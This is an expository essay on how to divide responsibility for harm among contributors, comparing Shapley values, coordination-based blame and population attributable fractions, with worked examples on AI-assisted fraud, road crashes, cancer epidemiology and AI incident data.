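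The mathematics also doesn't determine which players belong together. *Highly mutually dependent unions and new axiomatizations of the Owen value* (2025) uses a definition in which every player belongs to exactly one group. Grouping models by what they do is natural when the concern is that one could replace another. But if one company owned both model A and the payment channel, a regulator might want to group those two instead, and would have to choose between the two groupings.

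### Who counts as a player

Even without groups, the shares depend on how finely the assessor divides the contributors. Suppose the crew has three members and the fraud needs all of them. If the assessor counts them separately, they and the channel are four necessary players, and each gets 23.3. The crew's total rises from 41.7 to 70, the channel's share falls from 41.7 to 23.3, and the two models get 3.3 each. Sempere found a similar effect in a vaccination example where a charity's reminders lead another 500,000 people to use a government's clinics. The charity gets credit for 250,000 of them if the government counts as one player, but only about 45,000 if it counts as ten agencies that are all necessary.

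Splitting a player increases its total share if the player is necessary and reduces it if the player is replaceable. The developer of A could exploit this by releasing the same model under ten names. The crew would then have eleven models to choose from, and the ten copies together would bear 1.2 units of the harm, compared with 8.3 for the single model. The same problem arises, without anyone trying to cheat, when other people copy and lightly modify an open-weight model.

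An assessor could also treat the crew and the channel as background, which leaves A and B as the only players, with 50 each. Model A's share of the same fraud is therefore 8.3, 16.7 or 50, depending on whether the assessor uses four separate players, groups the models, or counts only the models. Anyone who publishes a share needs to list the players, just as anyone who publishes a marginal risk needs to state the baseline.

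Courts have partly avoided the question. Friedenberg and Halpern describe joint and several liability, under which a victim can recover the full damages from any one of the responsible parties, which then has to pursue the others for their shares. If the crew has vanished, a developer or payment company held liable in this way could have to pay all the damages, whatever its share. Shares matter when the parties that can pay divide the damages among themselves. Friedenberg and Halpern also cite Ferey and Dehez (2016), who applied the Shapley value to cases in which the damage each person causes depends on what earlier people did, and found that the results seemed to fit some past court decisions.

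### Blame and the ability to coordinate

Friedenberg and Halpern divide blame instead of harm. They start with a village of 100 fishermen whose lake will lose all its fish if ten or more of them overfish. Each expects at least ten others to overfish, so each does too, and the fish die out. No fisherman could have changed much alone, so if we measure blame one person at a time, almost nobody is to blame.

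Their solution is to ask what a group could have done by coordinating. A group's blame is the largest reduction in the probability of the bad outcome that it could have brought about, discounted for the cost:

blame = reduction in probability × (M − extra cost) ÷ M.

M is a number larger than any of the costs, and it sets how much cost counts. The village is very much to blame if the fishermen could easily have agreed on fines, but hardly at all if no two of them speak the same language. The Shapley formula divides the whole group's blame among its members, using each smaller group's blame in place of v(S).

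In a second example, a bill needs four votes from a committee of seven, and five members vote no. One of them believed that each of the other members had a 60% chance of voting yes, that members could raise those chances by pressing one another, and that changing her vote would cost her 2,000 units. Given these beliefs, the committee's blame is 0.390 and hers is 0.073. If changing her vote had cost only 500 units, her blame would be 0.120 and the committee's would be the same. If she had thought the pressure less effective, the committee's blame would fall to 0.317, but hers would rise slightly to 0.079 because her vote would have mattered more. Even a member who voted yes gets 0.022, since she could have pressed the others.

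Under this approach, how much blame the developers of A and B bear depends on whether they could have agreed to add safeguards. Neither could have prevented the fraud alone. If they could easily have prevented it together, and they are the only players, each bears half the blame. If an agreement was practically impossible, neither bears much. This seems closer to how people judge responsibility than counting arrival orders does, but it is hard to apply because the assessor has to estimate how hard it would have been for rivals to cooperate and decide whose beliefs to use. Friedenberg and Halpern allow either the person's own beliefs or those that society thinks the person should have had.

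Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, object that blame based on Shapley values falls most heavily on whoever contributes most to a shared task and ignores what an AI system ought to have known. They consider a system that decides cases alone when it is confident and refers the rest to a person. If it confidently makes a mistake that the person would also have made, referring the case would have changed nothing, so under the null-player axiom the failure to refer it gets no share of the blame. Qi and colleagues still hold the AI and the designer of the referral mechanism responsible, because a well-designed system should ask for help when help might be useful.

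Similarly, in the fraud example, the crew and the payment channel each get 41.7, although the crew planned the crime and the channel may be a bank that did not know about it. The Shapley value does not reflect intention or knowledge unless someone builds them into v(S).

### Road crashes and simulated markets

Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) automate this kind of attribution in *Who is Responsible?*, which calculates a "degree of responsibility" for each vehicle in a crash. At each moment in the crash record, their program switches some of the vehicles to the safest available action while the others repeat what they did. After that moment, every vehicle drives as safely as it can. The program calculates how likely a crash would still have been, repeats this for every set of vehicles, and uses Shapley's formula to divide the reduction in risk. It then scales the shares to add up to 1.

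Niu and colleagues tried this method on three crashes based on US government records, which they recreated in a driving simulator. In the first, a car hit a pedestrian while another car drove alongside. The method gave the car that hit the pedestrian a responsibility of 1 and the other 0. In the second, a car making a U-turn collided with a motorcycle. The car and the motorcycle got 0.5 each, and a third vehicle got 0. In the third, a vehicle joining a highway from a petrol station collided with a truck that was keeping to its lane, and the joining vehicle got 1.

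These are sensible answers to fairly easy cases. The equal split for the U-turn is the most debatable, since traffic law might well put more of the blame on the driver who turned. Niu and colleagues acknowledge that their measure leaves out law and custom. The analysis also slowed quickly as vehicles were added, from three seconds or less for the two-vehicle crashes to 88 seconds for the three-vehicle crash.

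To save time, Niu and colleagues propose screening out any vehicle that could not have made the crash noticeably less likely by changing only its own action. This is a leave-one-out test, so if two vehicles each did enough to cause a crash alone, the screen could remove both before the Shapley calculation.

Tang, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems*, apply the method to simulated societies whose members are language models. They study an economy, a financial market and a social network, and look for events such as runaway inflation or a market crash. Each action by each agent counts as a separate player. To find v(S), they rerun the simulation with the actions in S unchanged and replace the rest with actions that experts have marked as safe. They then add up the shares by time, by agent and by type of behaviour.

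In the economy, most of the risk had built up long before the event. When the accumulated risk passed nine-tenths of the danger threshold, between 46% and 79% of the run remained on average, depending on which language model played the agents. In the social network, less than 2% remained at that point, so the risk appeared almost at the moment of the event. Tang and colleagues also conclude that a few agents usually drive an extreme event and that those agents tend to behave erratically. The link with erratic behaviour was strong in the economy and the market, with average correlations between 0.51 and 0.85, but much less consistent in the social network, where the correlation was slightly negative for one model.

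None of these studies divides the harm of a real crime between an AI model and the people who used it. The closest is the SaferAI team's work on cyberattacks, which divides an estimated harm among the factors in a risk model. In the simulations, researchers could rerun events with some of the participants behaving differently, which an investigator of a real fraud could not do.

### Shares as a guide to decisions

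Some people have wanted to use Shapley values to guide choices as well as divide credit. Sempere argues in a post that people who share a goal do better by maximising their Shapley values than their leave-one-out effects. In one example, Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. They can jointly fund a $2,000 project worth 15 units of benefit, or each can fund a separate $1,000 project worth 10. If both back the joint project, each has a leave-one-out effect of 15, because the project needs both of them. Each would have an effect of only 10 with a separate project, so if they maximise leave-one-out effects, both choose the joint project and produce 15 units instead of 20. Their Shapley values are 7.5 each for the joint project and 10 each for the separate ones, so maximising Shapley values leads them to choose the separate projects.

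Sempere also considers ten people who each copy and release GPT-2, an early language model, when the first release does all the damage. Each person's leave-one-out effect is zero, but the Shapley value assigns each of them a tenth of the damage, so the shares add up to the total.

Readers replied that the argument fails once the other person has committed. If Bob has already paid $1,000 towards the joint project, Alice can complete it and add 15 units, or fund her own project and add 10. If she credited herself with only a 7.5-unit share of the joint project, she would make the worse choice. Defenders of the Shapley value answered that this misapplies it, since Bob's payment is now fixed and he should no longer count as a player. With Alice as the only player, her Shapley value is 15. That answer is fair, but the Shapley value for a single player equals the leave-one-out effect, so Alice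 could have used the leave-one-out effect directly.

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, had already attacked the idea of choosing acts by one's share of the joint result, which he called the Share-of-the-Total View. In his first case, a hundred miners are trapped and four people can raise them to safety. Five people are willing to help, but one of them could instead save ten other people alone. If all five go to the mine, each has a share of 20 lives, so choosing by shares favors the mine over saving the ten. But the other four would have saved all the miners anyway, so the fifth person's help saves no one and the ten other people die.

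In his second case, only four people can help, and one of them could instead save fifty people elsewhere. Each rescuer's share is 25 lives, so under this view that person should leave, and a hundred people die instead of fifty. The rescuers in each case are interchangeable, so their Shapley values equal these shares, 20 and 25 lives, and the objection applies to them too.

Parfit tries to repair the view. In the first case, he subtracts what the fifth rescuer takes from the others' shares. Each of the other four would have had 25 lives without the fifth person and has 20 with them. Their total loss is 20, which reduces the fifth person's share from 20 to zero. In the second case, he adds the 75 lives that the other three could not have saved without the fourth person to that person's share of 25, for a total of 100. Both answers are now right, but each is the difference that the person's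 choice makes, not a share of the total. Parfit concludes that people should compare these differences when they decide whom to help.

His two cases apply directly to decisions about AI. Suppose the developer of A can afford either to withhold the model or to pay for a public warning about fraud, but not both.

| | Shapley value of A | Harm prevented by withholding A | Harm prevented by the warning | Better choice |
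|---|---|---|---|---|
| B is already out | 8.3 | 0 | 5 | The warning |
| No other model exists | 33.3 | 100 | 50 | Withholding A |

Comparing the warning with A's share gives the wrong answer in both cases. Shapley values would distort fines for the same reason. If a regulator charged each developer its Shapley value, the developer of the only model would pay 33.3 for a release that made 100 units of harm possible, while a second developer would pay 8.3 for a release that added no harm.

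The case for considering everyone together is stronger when the choices are still open, as Alice's and Bob's were at the start. *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals*, a later post in the same debate, even calls the Shapley value "indisputably correct" for cooperation. But a positive Shapley value is not always a reason to take part. Suppose three teams could each try to develop a vaccine at a cost of 2, with an independent 50% chance of success, and having at least one vaccine is worth 8. If all three try, the expected benefit is 7 and the cost is 6, leaving 1, so each team has a Shapley value of a third. Because these values are positive, all three might go ahead. With only two teams, the expected benefit is 6 and the cost is 4, leaving 2. The third team adds 1 in expected benefit but costs 2, so it should do something else.

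People who can talk to one another, as Alice and Bob could, can compare the possible plans and choose the best one without calculating shares. Shares may still help them agree on how to divide the costs or the credit afterwards.

### Estimating every combination

The most practical objection is that the formula requires so much information. An assessor needs a value of v for every combination of contributors, and each new contributor doubles the number of combinations. Four contributors have 16, ten have 1,024, and twenty have more than a million.

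Sampling can avoid much of the arithmetic. Tang and colleagues tested this on small simulations with twenty actions, from four agents over five time steps. They compared estimates from random samples with the exact Shapley values. With a sample size of 1,000, the similarity between the two was above 0.99 on average, where 1 means the proportions match perfectly. With a sample size of ten, it fell as low as 0.66.

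Sampling does not help when nobody knows the values to sample. A leave-one-out effect requires estimating only one world that did not happen. The Shapley value also requires estimates for worlds very unlike the real one, and those estimates can change the shares a lot. Suppose that in the fraud, a crew with a model but no payment channel could take $20,000 instead of nothing by having victims send gift cards. The harm with everything available would still be 100 units, and the leave-one-out effects of A and B would still be zero. But the channel's share would fall from 41.7 to 33.3, the crew's would rise to 46.7, and each model's would rise from 8.3 to 10. An assessor who had watched only the real fraud, in which the channel was always available, would have little evidence about what the crew could have done without it.

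The assessor must also specify what replaces a missing contributor. Niu and colleagues substitute the safest action a vehicle could have taken, while Tang and colleagues have experts choose a safe action. For an AI model, the replacement might be no model, the best model of 2023 or a hired writer, and the assessor must choose one for every combination that excludes the model.

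## Population attributable fractions

A population attributable fraction (PAF) is the share of the total harm that would disappear without a given exposure. Epidemiologists call a possible cause an "exposure", such as smoking or, in a study of misuse, the use of an AI model. The harm that would disappear is the joint effect from the fraud example. A PAF requires estimates of the harm only in the actual world and in one without the exposure, whereas a Shapley value requires an estimate for every combination of contributors.

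Ferguson and O’Connell (2024), in *Estimating and displaying population attributable fractions using the R package*, define it as

PAF = [P(Y = 1) − P(Y₀ = 1)] ÷ P(Y = 1).

P(Y = 1) is the probability that a randomly chosen member of the population has the disease, and P(Y₀ = 1) is the same probability in a hypothetical population without the exposure. If the PAF of smoking for heart failure in Ireland is 12%, then 12% of the cases there would not occur if nobody smoked and little else was different.

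The second probability is about what would happen without the exposure, which may differ from what happens to people who currently avoid it. Ferguson, O'Connell and O'Donnell (2020), in *Revisiting sequential attributable fractions*, criticise an older definition that compared the population's risk with that of its least exposed members. Under that definition, much heart disease could be attributed to doctor visits, because people with heart disease see doctors more often. They also note that "eliminating" a risk factor means imagining that it was never there. A world in which message-writing models had never existed differs from the world after a ban, because crews would still have the scripts and contacts that the models had helped them build up. The PAF also leaves out harms that a model contributed to but that would have happened without it.

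### Levin's formula

The best-known way to calculate a PAF is a formula that Levin published in 1953:

PAF = p(RR − 1) ÷ [1 + p(RR − 1)].

Here p is the prevalence (the share of the population with the exposure) and RR is the relative risk (the risk with the exposure divided by the risk without it). Relative risk is uplift stated as a ratio. If r is the risk without the exposure, the average risk in the whole population is r[1 + p(RR − 1)]. If nobody were exposed, the average would be r, so the excess is rp(RR − 1). Dividing the excess by the average risk gives the PAF.

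For a crime, the population could be all the attempts made in a year, and the outcome would be success instead of disease. Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts, 10% of attempts succeed without a model, and using a model makes success 1.8 times as likely. If a fifth of the attempts use the model, 36 of those 200 succeed, along with 80 of the other 800. Of the 116 successes, 100 would have happened without the model, so the PAF is 16 ÷ 116, or about 14%.

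| Share of attempts using the model | Relative risk | PAF |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.8 | 14% |
| 80% | 1.8 | 39% |
| 20% | 3 | 29% |
| 5% | 5 | 17% |

A model that gives a modest uplift to most criminals can therefore account for more crime than one that gives a large uplift to a few. Lee and Wu (2023), in *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data*, found a similar pattern in deaths from oral cancer among men in Taiwan. Chewing betel quid multiplied the death rate by 3.81 and smoking by 2.09, but 52% of the men smoked and 19% chewed. Each habit acting without the other accounted for nearly the same share of deaths, 18.5% for betel quid and 19.7% for smoking.

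The calculation for the crime assumed that the model did not change the number of attempts. If half of the 200 attempts that used the model would not have happened without it, the world without the model has 900 attempts and 90 successes, and the PAF rises from 14% to 22%. An assessor who uses Levin's formula with a relative risk per attempt will miss this volume uplift.

### Skilled criminals and adjusted risks

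Criminals who use AI may also differ from those who don't. Suppose half of the 1,000 attempts come from skilled crews, who succeed 20% of the time unaided, and half from unskilled crews, who succeed 5% of the time. The skilled crews use the model in 300 of their 500 attempts and the unskilled crews in 100 of theirs. The model makes success 1.8 times as likely for both. Together they succeed 177 times. Without the model they would have succeeded 125 times, so the true PAF is 52 ÷ 177, or 29%.

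An analyst with no data on the crews' skill would find that 29% of attempts with the model succeeded, compared with 10% of attempts without it, a relative risk of 2.9. Levin's formula would then give a PAF of 44%. Skill confounds this estimate because it makes crews more likely both to use the model and to succeed, so the analyst would attribute the effect of skill to the model.

The obvious remedy is to compare skilled crews with skilled crews and unskilled with unskilled, which gives the correct relative risk of 1.8. But Levin's formula is still wrong with that number, and now gives 24%. A formula by Miettinen works:

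PAF = (share of cases that had the exposure) × (RR − 1) ÷ RR.

The model was in use in 117 of the 177 successes, or 66%, which gives 66% × 0.8 ÷ 1.8 = 29%. Erren and Morfeld (2011) raise this problem in *Attributing the burden of cancer at work*, a critique of estimates of how many British cancers are due to work, including shift work. They cite an analysis in which putting adjusted risks into Levin's formula biased the fraction by around 20%.

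A PAF estimate also depends on how finely an analyst measures exposure. In an example that Erren and Morfeld cite, researchers applied Swedish risk estimates to the United States and got a PAF of 25% when they sorted people into exposed and unexposed, but 15% when they used three levels of exposure. "Used AI" is a similarly crude category, since it could cover both a crew that translated one email and a crew that ran its whole operation with AI agents.

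A broad definition of a risk factor can also inflate the fraction until it means very little. Levine (2006), in *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?*, points out that if being over 15 counts as a risk factor for breast cancer, its PAF is 100%. Similarly, if "AI" includes the software that ranks posts on a social network, a very large share of online fraud may depend on AI, but knowing this doesn't help someone decide what to do about chatbots.

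### Why fractions can add up to more than 100%

Rothman and Greenland illustrate the overlap between causes with hypothetical rates of head and neck cancer, in cases per 100,000 people per year:

| | Don't drink alcohol | Drink alcohol |
|---|---|---|
| Don't smoke | 1 | 3 |
| Smoke | 4 | 12 |

This calculation assumes that the differences are all causal. If the people who both smoke and drink had never smoked, their rate would be 3 instead of 12, so smoking accounts for 9 of every 12 cases, or 75%. If they had never drunk alcohol, their rate would be 4, so alcohol accounts for 8 of every 12, or 67%. The two fractions add up to 142%.

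On the simplest reading of these rates, 1 of the 12 cases would happen anyway, 3 need smoking but not alcohol, 2 need alcohol but not smoking, and 6 need both. Removing either habit prevents those 6 cases, so they count towards both fractions. Real estimates also count some deaths more than once. Lee and Wu quote global estimates that attribute 39.1% of deaths from oesophageal cancer to smoking, 31.8% to alcohol, 19.0% to eating little fruit, 18.6% to high body weight and 7.3% to chewing tobacco, which add up to 115.8%.

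The fractions of cancer attributed to different causes can add up to more than 100%, because a cancer that needed both asbestos and tobacco counts toward both. Rothman and Greenland describe a dispute from the 1970s in which critics overlooked this. Scientists at the US National Institutes of Health had proposed in an unpublished paper that as much as 40% of cancer was due to exposures at work. Critics added up the percentages for smoking, diet, alcohol and other causes, and objected that much less than 40% was left. The estimate may have been too high, but this objection didn't show that it was. It would be the same mistake to argue that AI can't matter much to fraud because weak checks by banks already explain 80% of it.

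*Health equity and the fallacy of treating causes of population health* (Krieger, 2017) shows how persistent the mistake is. In 1981 the epidemiologists Richard Doll and Richard Peto published a famous table of the causes of cancer deaths in the United States, with best estimates such as 35% for diet and 30% for tobacco. The best estimates added up to 97%. Doll and Peto knew that the true fractions overlapped and said they hoped nobody would add them up, but people did. According to Krieger, a 1985 revision of the table had nearly the same figures and a new row giving the total as "200 or more".

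Krieger also criticizes a 2015 article in *Science* that attributed two-thirds of cancer to chance. The article reported a correlation of 0.81 between how often the stem cells in a tissue divide and how often it develops cancer. Squaring 0.81 gives about 0.65, so cell division statistically accounts for about 65% of the variation in cancer risk between tissues. This is not the share of cancers caused by chance, so it doesn't follow that everything else causes only 35% of them.

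Rothman and Greenland give an example of how an outcome can depend on a cause that explains none of the variation in it. Chickens develop yellow shanks only if they have certain genes and eat yellow corn. A farmer who feeds yellow corn to several breeds sees only one breed turn yellow, and concludes that the trait is genetic. Another farmer, who keeps only that breed and feeds some of the birds white corn, concludes that the trait comes from the diet. Likewise, if every fraud crew used the same model, the model would explain none of the difference in their earnings, even if no crew could operate without it.

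Krieger also criticises County Health Rankings, which scores American counties on health and gives 40% of the weight to social and economic factors, 30% to behaviour, 20% to clinical care and 10% to the physical environment. *Pivoting from decomposing correlates to developing solutions* accepts such weights for a ranking if the people who choose them say plainly that they are value judgements, but argues that they are not findings about causes and are no basis for policy. That seems right, and it would apply equally to an index that gave AI 20% of the weight in a fraud risk score.

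### Sequential and average fractions

It is possible to divide the burden of several causes without counting any case twice, although the result depends on a rule. Eide and Gefeller proposed one in 1995. Remove the causes one at a time and credit each with the cases that disappear when it goes. These credits are called sequential attributable fractions. For the people who both smoke and drink:

| Order of removal | Smoking | Alcohol | Joint |
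|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking first | 75% (from 12 to 3) | 17% (from 3 to 1) | 92% |
| Alcohol first | 25% (from 4 to 1) | 67% (from 12 to 4) | 92% |
| Average | 50% | 42% | 92% |

The joint fraction is the same in either order, because both orders end with a rate of 1. The last row is the average attributable fraction, the mean over all possible orders. The remaining 8% is the one case in 12 that neither habit caused.

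The average fraction is a Shapley value. Let v(S) be the rate that the exposures in S add to the background rate of 1. Then v is 3 for smoking, 2 for alcohol and 11 for both. Smoking adds 3 if it is included first and 9 if it is included second, an average of 6. Alcohol adds 2 or 8, an average of 5. Dividing by the total rate of 12 gives average fractions of 50% for smoking and 42% for alcohol. Eide and Gefeller remove causes, while Shapley adds players, but both methods give the same result because they average over every order.

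The rule that Luo and colleagues applied to smoking and asbestos also gives 50% and 42% for these rates. Their split for each type of person, such as those who needed both exposures to become ill, is a Shapley value. Shapley values are linear, so averaging them over the types gives the Shapley value for the group.

These figures apply only to people with both habits. For a whole population, the fractions also depend on how many people have each habit. If a quarter of the population falls in each cell of the table, the average rate is 5. It would be 2 without smoking, 2.5 without alcohol and 1 without either. The PAF is then 60% for smoking and 50% for alcohol, and the joint PAF is 80%. The average fractions are 45% for smoking and 35% for alcohol.

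Lee and Wu prefer to leave the overlap undivided. Their method would report 25% for smoking alone, 17% for alcohol alone, 50% for the two in combination and 8% for the background. A reader can then work out what removing a habit would achieve by adding its own share to the combined one, which gives 25% + 50% = 75% for smoking. In Taiwan, 18.5% of oral cancer deaths were due to betel quid alone and 27.1% to smoking and betel quid in combination, so a programme that ended betel chewing could prevent 45.6% of deaths. An average fraction would understate this effect because it gives betel quid only half of the combined share.

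Sequential fractions are more useful than average fractions for choosing what to do next. In simulated stroke data, Ferguson and O'Connell estimated an average fraction of 3.9% for diabetes. But if smoking and high blood pressure had already been eliminated, eliminating diabetes would prevent only 2.3% of the original number of strokes.

### Causes that affect one another

Some causes of a harm lead to other causes of it. A mother's smoking during pregnancy can cause low birth weight, and both raise the child's risk of a mild intellectual disability. Mason and Tu (2008), in *Partitioning the population attributable fraction for a sequential chain of effects*, argue that part of the harm from low birth weight should therefore be attributed to smoking. Eide and Gefeller had suggested removing the cause with the largest attributable fraction first, but Mason and Tu follow the order in which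 the causes act.

In one of Mason and Tu's invented datasets, 1,250 children have an earlier risk factor, A, and 500 of those also have a later one, B. The PAF of A, calculated the ordinary way, is 26.7%. Children with A are 1.2 times as likely to have B as other children, so they divide the 500 by 1.2 to get 417, the number who would have had both if A had no effect on B. They move the other 83 to the group with A only and recalculate. The adjusted PAF of B is 18.3%, and the two PAFs add up to the joint PAF of 45%.

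Fraud could work the same way. If cheap message-writing models draw new crews into the business, and those crews then hire money launderers, the models cause some of the growth in laundering. An analyst who took the demand for launderers as given would attribute all of that growth to the launderers.

With many causes, this adjustment becomes hard to do by hand. Ferguson and colleagues use a Bayesian network whose arrows stand for causes, with a statistical model for each factor. To remove a factor, they set it to its harmless level for everyone and simulate everything it affects. Removing physical inactivity, for example, also changes people's blood pressure and weight. They count the strokes that remain, then remove the next factor from this altered population, and repeat until no factors are left.

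They applied this to ten risk factors in INTERSTROKE, a study of stroke patients and comparable people without strokes in 32 countries. Ten factors can be ordered in more than 3.6 million ways, so they drew 10,000 orders at random. The joint fraction for all ten factors was 88.6%. High blood pressure had the largest average fraction, at 23.0%, followed by inactivity at 19.5%. When the network left out the factors' effects on one another, inactivity's average fraction fell to 16.5%, because part of it was attributed to blood pressure and other later factors instead.

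The results depend on the accuracy of the diagram, which Ferguson and colleagues call a rough approximation at best. They suspect that some people drink less because they already have heart trouble, which would make alcohol look safer than it is. Reverse causation could easily distort a study of AI too. If crews turn to AI when filters start to catch their old messages, the crews using it will be those already struggling, and the model will look less useful than it is.

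### When another tool is available

Suppose again that criminals make 1,000 attempts, but now they use model A in 400, an equally good model B in another 400, and neither in the remaining 200. Attempts succeed 18% of the time with either model and 10% of the time without one, for a total of 164 successes.

| Comparison | Successes without the exposure | Fraction |
|---|---|---|
| Neither model exists | 100 | 39% |
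| A does not exist, and its users have no model | 132 | 20% |
| A does not exist, and half its users have B | 148 | 10% |
| A does not exist, and all its users have B | 164 | 0% |

The 39% is a PAF for models of this kind and the answer to the burden question. Each of the other rows is a possible answer for A. An analyst can't determine which is right from the records of the 1,000 attempts, because they cover only what A's users did, not what they would have done without A.

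An analyst might avoid the choice by comparing A's users with everyone else. The other 600 attempts succeed 15.3% of the time, so the relative risk is 1.17 and the fraction is 7%. Because 400 of those 600 attempts used B, this result is correct only if two-thirds of A's users would have switched to B, which nobody has checked. As more criminals use AI, the comparison group includes more people with a substitute, so the measured fraction for any one model shrinks even if AI as a whole is doing more harm.

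Levine mainly objects that people calculate population attributable fractions (PAFs) without saying how the exposure would be removed. Persuading people to eat better and giving them liposuction would both reduce obesity, but would have very different effects on the number of deaths. Levine thinks one can learn little about prevention from a PAF unless someone can name an intervention that removes the extra risk and changes nothing else. That condition is hard to meet for AI models. Withdrawing a hosted model sends its users to other models, while a filter that every bank adopts may reduce the success of all AI-written scams and leave the models in place.

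Removing one of two unequal tools can increase the harm. Erren and Morfeld give an example with two exposures that nobody has together. One doubles the risk and affects 20% of people, and the other triples it and affects 30%. They apply Levin's formula to each exposure, get 16.7% and 37.5%, and note that the total of 54% exceeds the joint fraction of 44%. The totals differ because each calculation wrongly treats people with the other exposure as unexposed. Counting those people at their actual risk gives fractions of 11% and 33%, which add up to 44%.

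Now suppose the exposures are a weaker and a stronger AI model. If the stronger model becomes unavailable and its users switch to the weaker one, harm falls by 17% instead of 33%. If the weaker model becomes unavailable and its users switch to the stronger one, harm rises by 11%.

The separate fractions can also add up to less than the joint fraction when the same people have both tools. In another of Mason and Tu's invented datasets, people with two risk factors have 12 cases, while adding the separate effects would predict 20. The fractions for the two factors add up to 33%, but the joint fraction is 52%. The remaining 19% represents 8 of the 42 cases, which would disappear only if both factors were removed. Mason and Tu report it as an interaction. Models A and B in the original fraud are the extreme case, with separate fractions of zero and a joint fraction of 100%.

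Lee and Wu's method doesn't work in that situation because it assumes that no two complete mechanisms are ready at the same moment. That assumption is reasonable for many diseases but false for a crew with two equally good models open on the same computer. Their formula would attribute 100% of the fraud to A, 100% to B and −100% to the combination.

### Data on AI and harm

No one seems to have published a population attributable fraction for AI in any kind of misuse. Judging by Miettinen's formula, estimating one would require a count of cases, a record of which ones involved a model, and a relative risk adjusted for differences between criminals who use AI and those who don't.

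A database of AI incidents can't show what share of all frauds involve AI, because it leaves out the frauds that don't. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) analyses one such database, the MIT AI Incident Tracker, which in June 2026 had 1,498 incidents, 567 of them classed under malicious actors. Each entry lists details such as the alleged developer, the alleged deployer and the people harmed, and rates the severity of several kinds of harm. But every incident in the tracker involves AI or some other automated system, so the share of its frauds that involve such systems is 100%, just as the share of smokers would be in a list of sick smokers.

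The databases are also incomplete. TIME reported in January 2026 that journalists cover only some incidents, that not all of those reach the AI Incident Database, and that part of the recent rise in recorded incidents comes from closer press attention. The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 require developers to report only the most serious incidents to the authorities. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) therefore treats counts from news-based databases as lower bounds on harm.

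The number of people using a system is usually harder to find than the number of incidents. Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, warns that this gap could undermine the new reporting laws. Without a denominator, nobody can tell whether a rise in incidents means AI has become more dangerous or just more common. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* suggests combining partial sources. For fraud with cloned voices, an analyst could multiply census figures by the share of survey respondents who have received scam calls. This would estimate how many people are at risk of the fraud, but not how many would have lost money to an ordinary phone scam.

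*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) builds a statistical model from incident reports, exposure proxies, reporting delays and Google searches, which help to separate real changes in risk from bursts of publicity. The exposure proxy for self-driving cars is good because California records the miles they drive. For deepfakes, the paper uses the number of stars that the main open-source programs have on the code-sharing site GitHub. That may track interest in the software fairly well, but many people who star a program never use it, and most users are not criminals.

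Developers know more about how their models are used. OpenAI could describe how a scam crew in Cambodia used ChatGPT, but not how much money the crew took. Developers also can't see the crews that use another company's model or none. AI's share of the work in their reports can be mistaken for the attributable fraction. Anthropic reported that AI did 80–90% of the work in an espionage campaign, but the attributable fraction could be anywhere from zero, if the spies would have managed without AI, to 100%.

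Police and banks know who lost money, but often can't tell whether a model wrote the messages. Suppose investigators examine 100 frauds, find a model in 40, rule it out in 20 and can't tell in the other 40. The share that involved a model is between 40% and 80%. With a relative risk of 1.8, the PAF is between 18% and 36%. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) uses similar bounds to allow for unreported incidents. It says the most direct source for the missing denominators is private audit data from the organisations that deploy the systems.

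The relative risk is harder still to estimate, because it depends on failed attempts, and few people report scam messages they ignored. Epidemiologists often handle this problem by comparing cases with a sample of non-cases. An email provider could similarly compare successful scam messages with a sample of failed ones. If a model wrote 60% of the successful messages and 45% of the failed ones, the odds ratio is (60 ÷ 40) ÷ (45 ÷ 55), or 1.83. Ferguson and O'Connell note that an odds ratio is close to the relative risk when the outcome is rare. Success is rare for most scams, so the PAF would be about 27%. This assumes investigators can recognise AI-written messages, which is getting harder.

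The population attributable fraction also assumes that there is no confounding. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* uses the E-value, which measures how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to explain an association completely. The formula is RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)), which gives 3 for a relative risk of 1.8. A confounder associated with both AI use and success by a factor of three could therefore produce the whole effect. Being a professional gang rather than a lone amateur may well be associated with both that strongly.

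Randomised trials remove this problem, so the relative risk could come from a trial and the prevalence from surveys or police records. The trial's participants and tasks would have to resemble real criminals and crimes, which is hard to achieve. The estimates are also imprecise. The laboratory trial with novices gave a pooled relative risk of 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If half of all novices attempting such a task used AI, it would account for 17% of the successes under Levin's formula, with a range from −15% to 45%.

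## Contributing to a harm that would have happened anyway

An attributable fraction covers a fixed period, such as 20 years of follow-up in a medical study or one year of fraud. It does not count someone who fell ill five years early because of the exposure but would have fallen ill before the period ended anyway. Similarly, when an AI model comes out a few months before an equally good rival, the fraction can miss harm done with the model, because criminals might have done much of it slightly later without the model.

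### Excess cases and etiologic cases

Greenland and Robins (1988), in *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions*, imagine former soldiers exposed to radiation by a nuclear weapons test. Some later develop leukaemia. The question of how many cases to attribute to the test could refer to excess cases or etiologic cases. An excess case is one that would not have occurred within the period studied without the exposure. An etiologic case is one in which the exposure played a causal part, even if the case would have occurred later without it. Etiologic cases therefore include every excess case.

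In the example, 24 of the soldiers develop leukaemia within 20 years, none of them in the first five years and six in the last five. Without the radiation there would have been 18 cases, so the excess is six, or 25%. At least two explanations fit these totals:

- The radiation "aged" everyone by five years, so all 24 fell ill five years early. The last six would still have been healthy at year 20, while the other 18 would have fallen ill later within the period. All 24 cases are etiologic.
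- The radiation caused mutations in six people, who developed leukaemia as a result, and had no effect on the other 18. Only six cases are etiologic.

From a perfect comparison group, researchers would learn that they should expect 18 cases without radiation, but that is true under both explanations. Studying more people would only give a more precise estimate of the excess. Greenland and Robins conclude that researchers can't divide the 18 into people the radiation harmed and people it didn't harm unless they make strong assumptions about the biology.

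The two counts can differ by the full number of deaths. Before modern life support, rabies killed everyone who developed its symptoms, so it was a cause of all those deaths. But all the victims would have been dead 120 years after infection even without rabies, so the excess at that point is zero.

### The bullet and the shell

Greenland and Robins also describe a soldier at the Somme. A machine-gun bullet kills him instantly, ten seconds before an artillery shell explodes in his trench. The bullet caused his death, whether he would otherwise have lived for ten more seconds or for seventy years.

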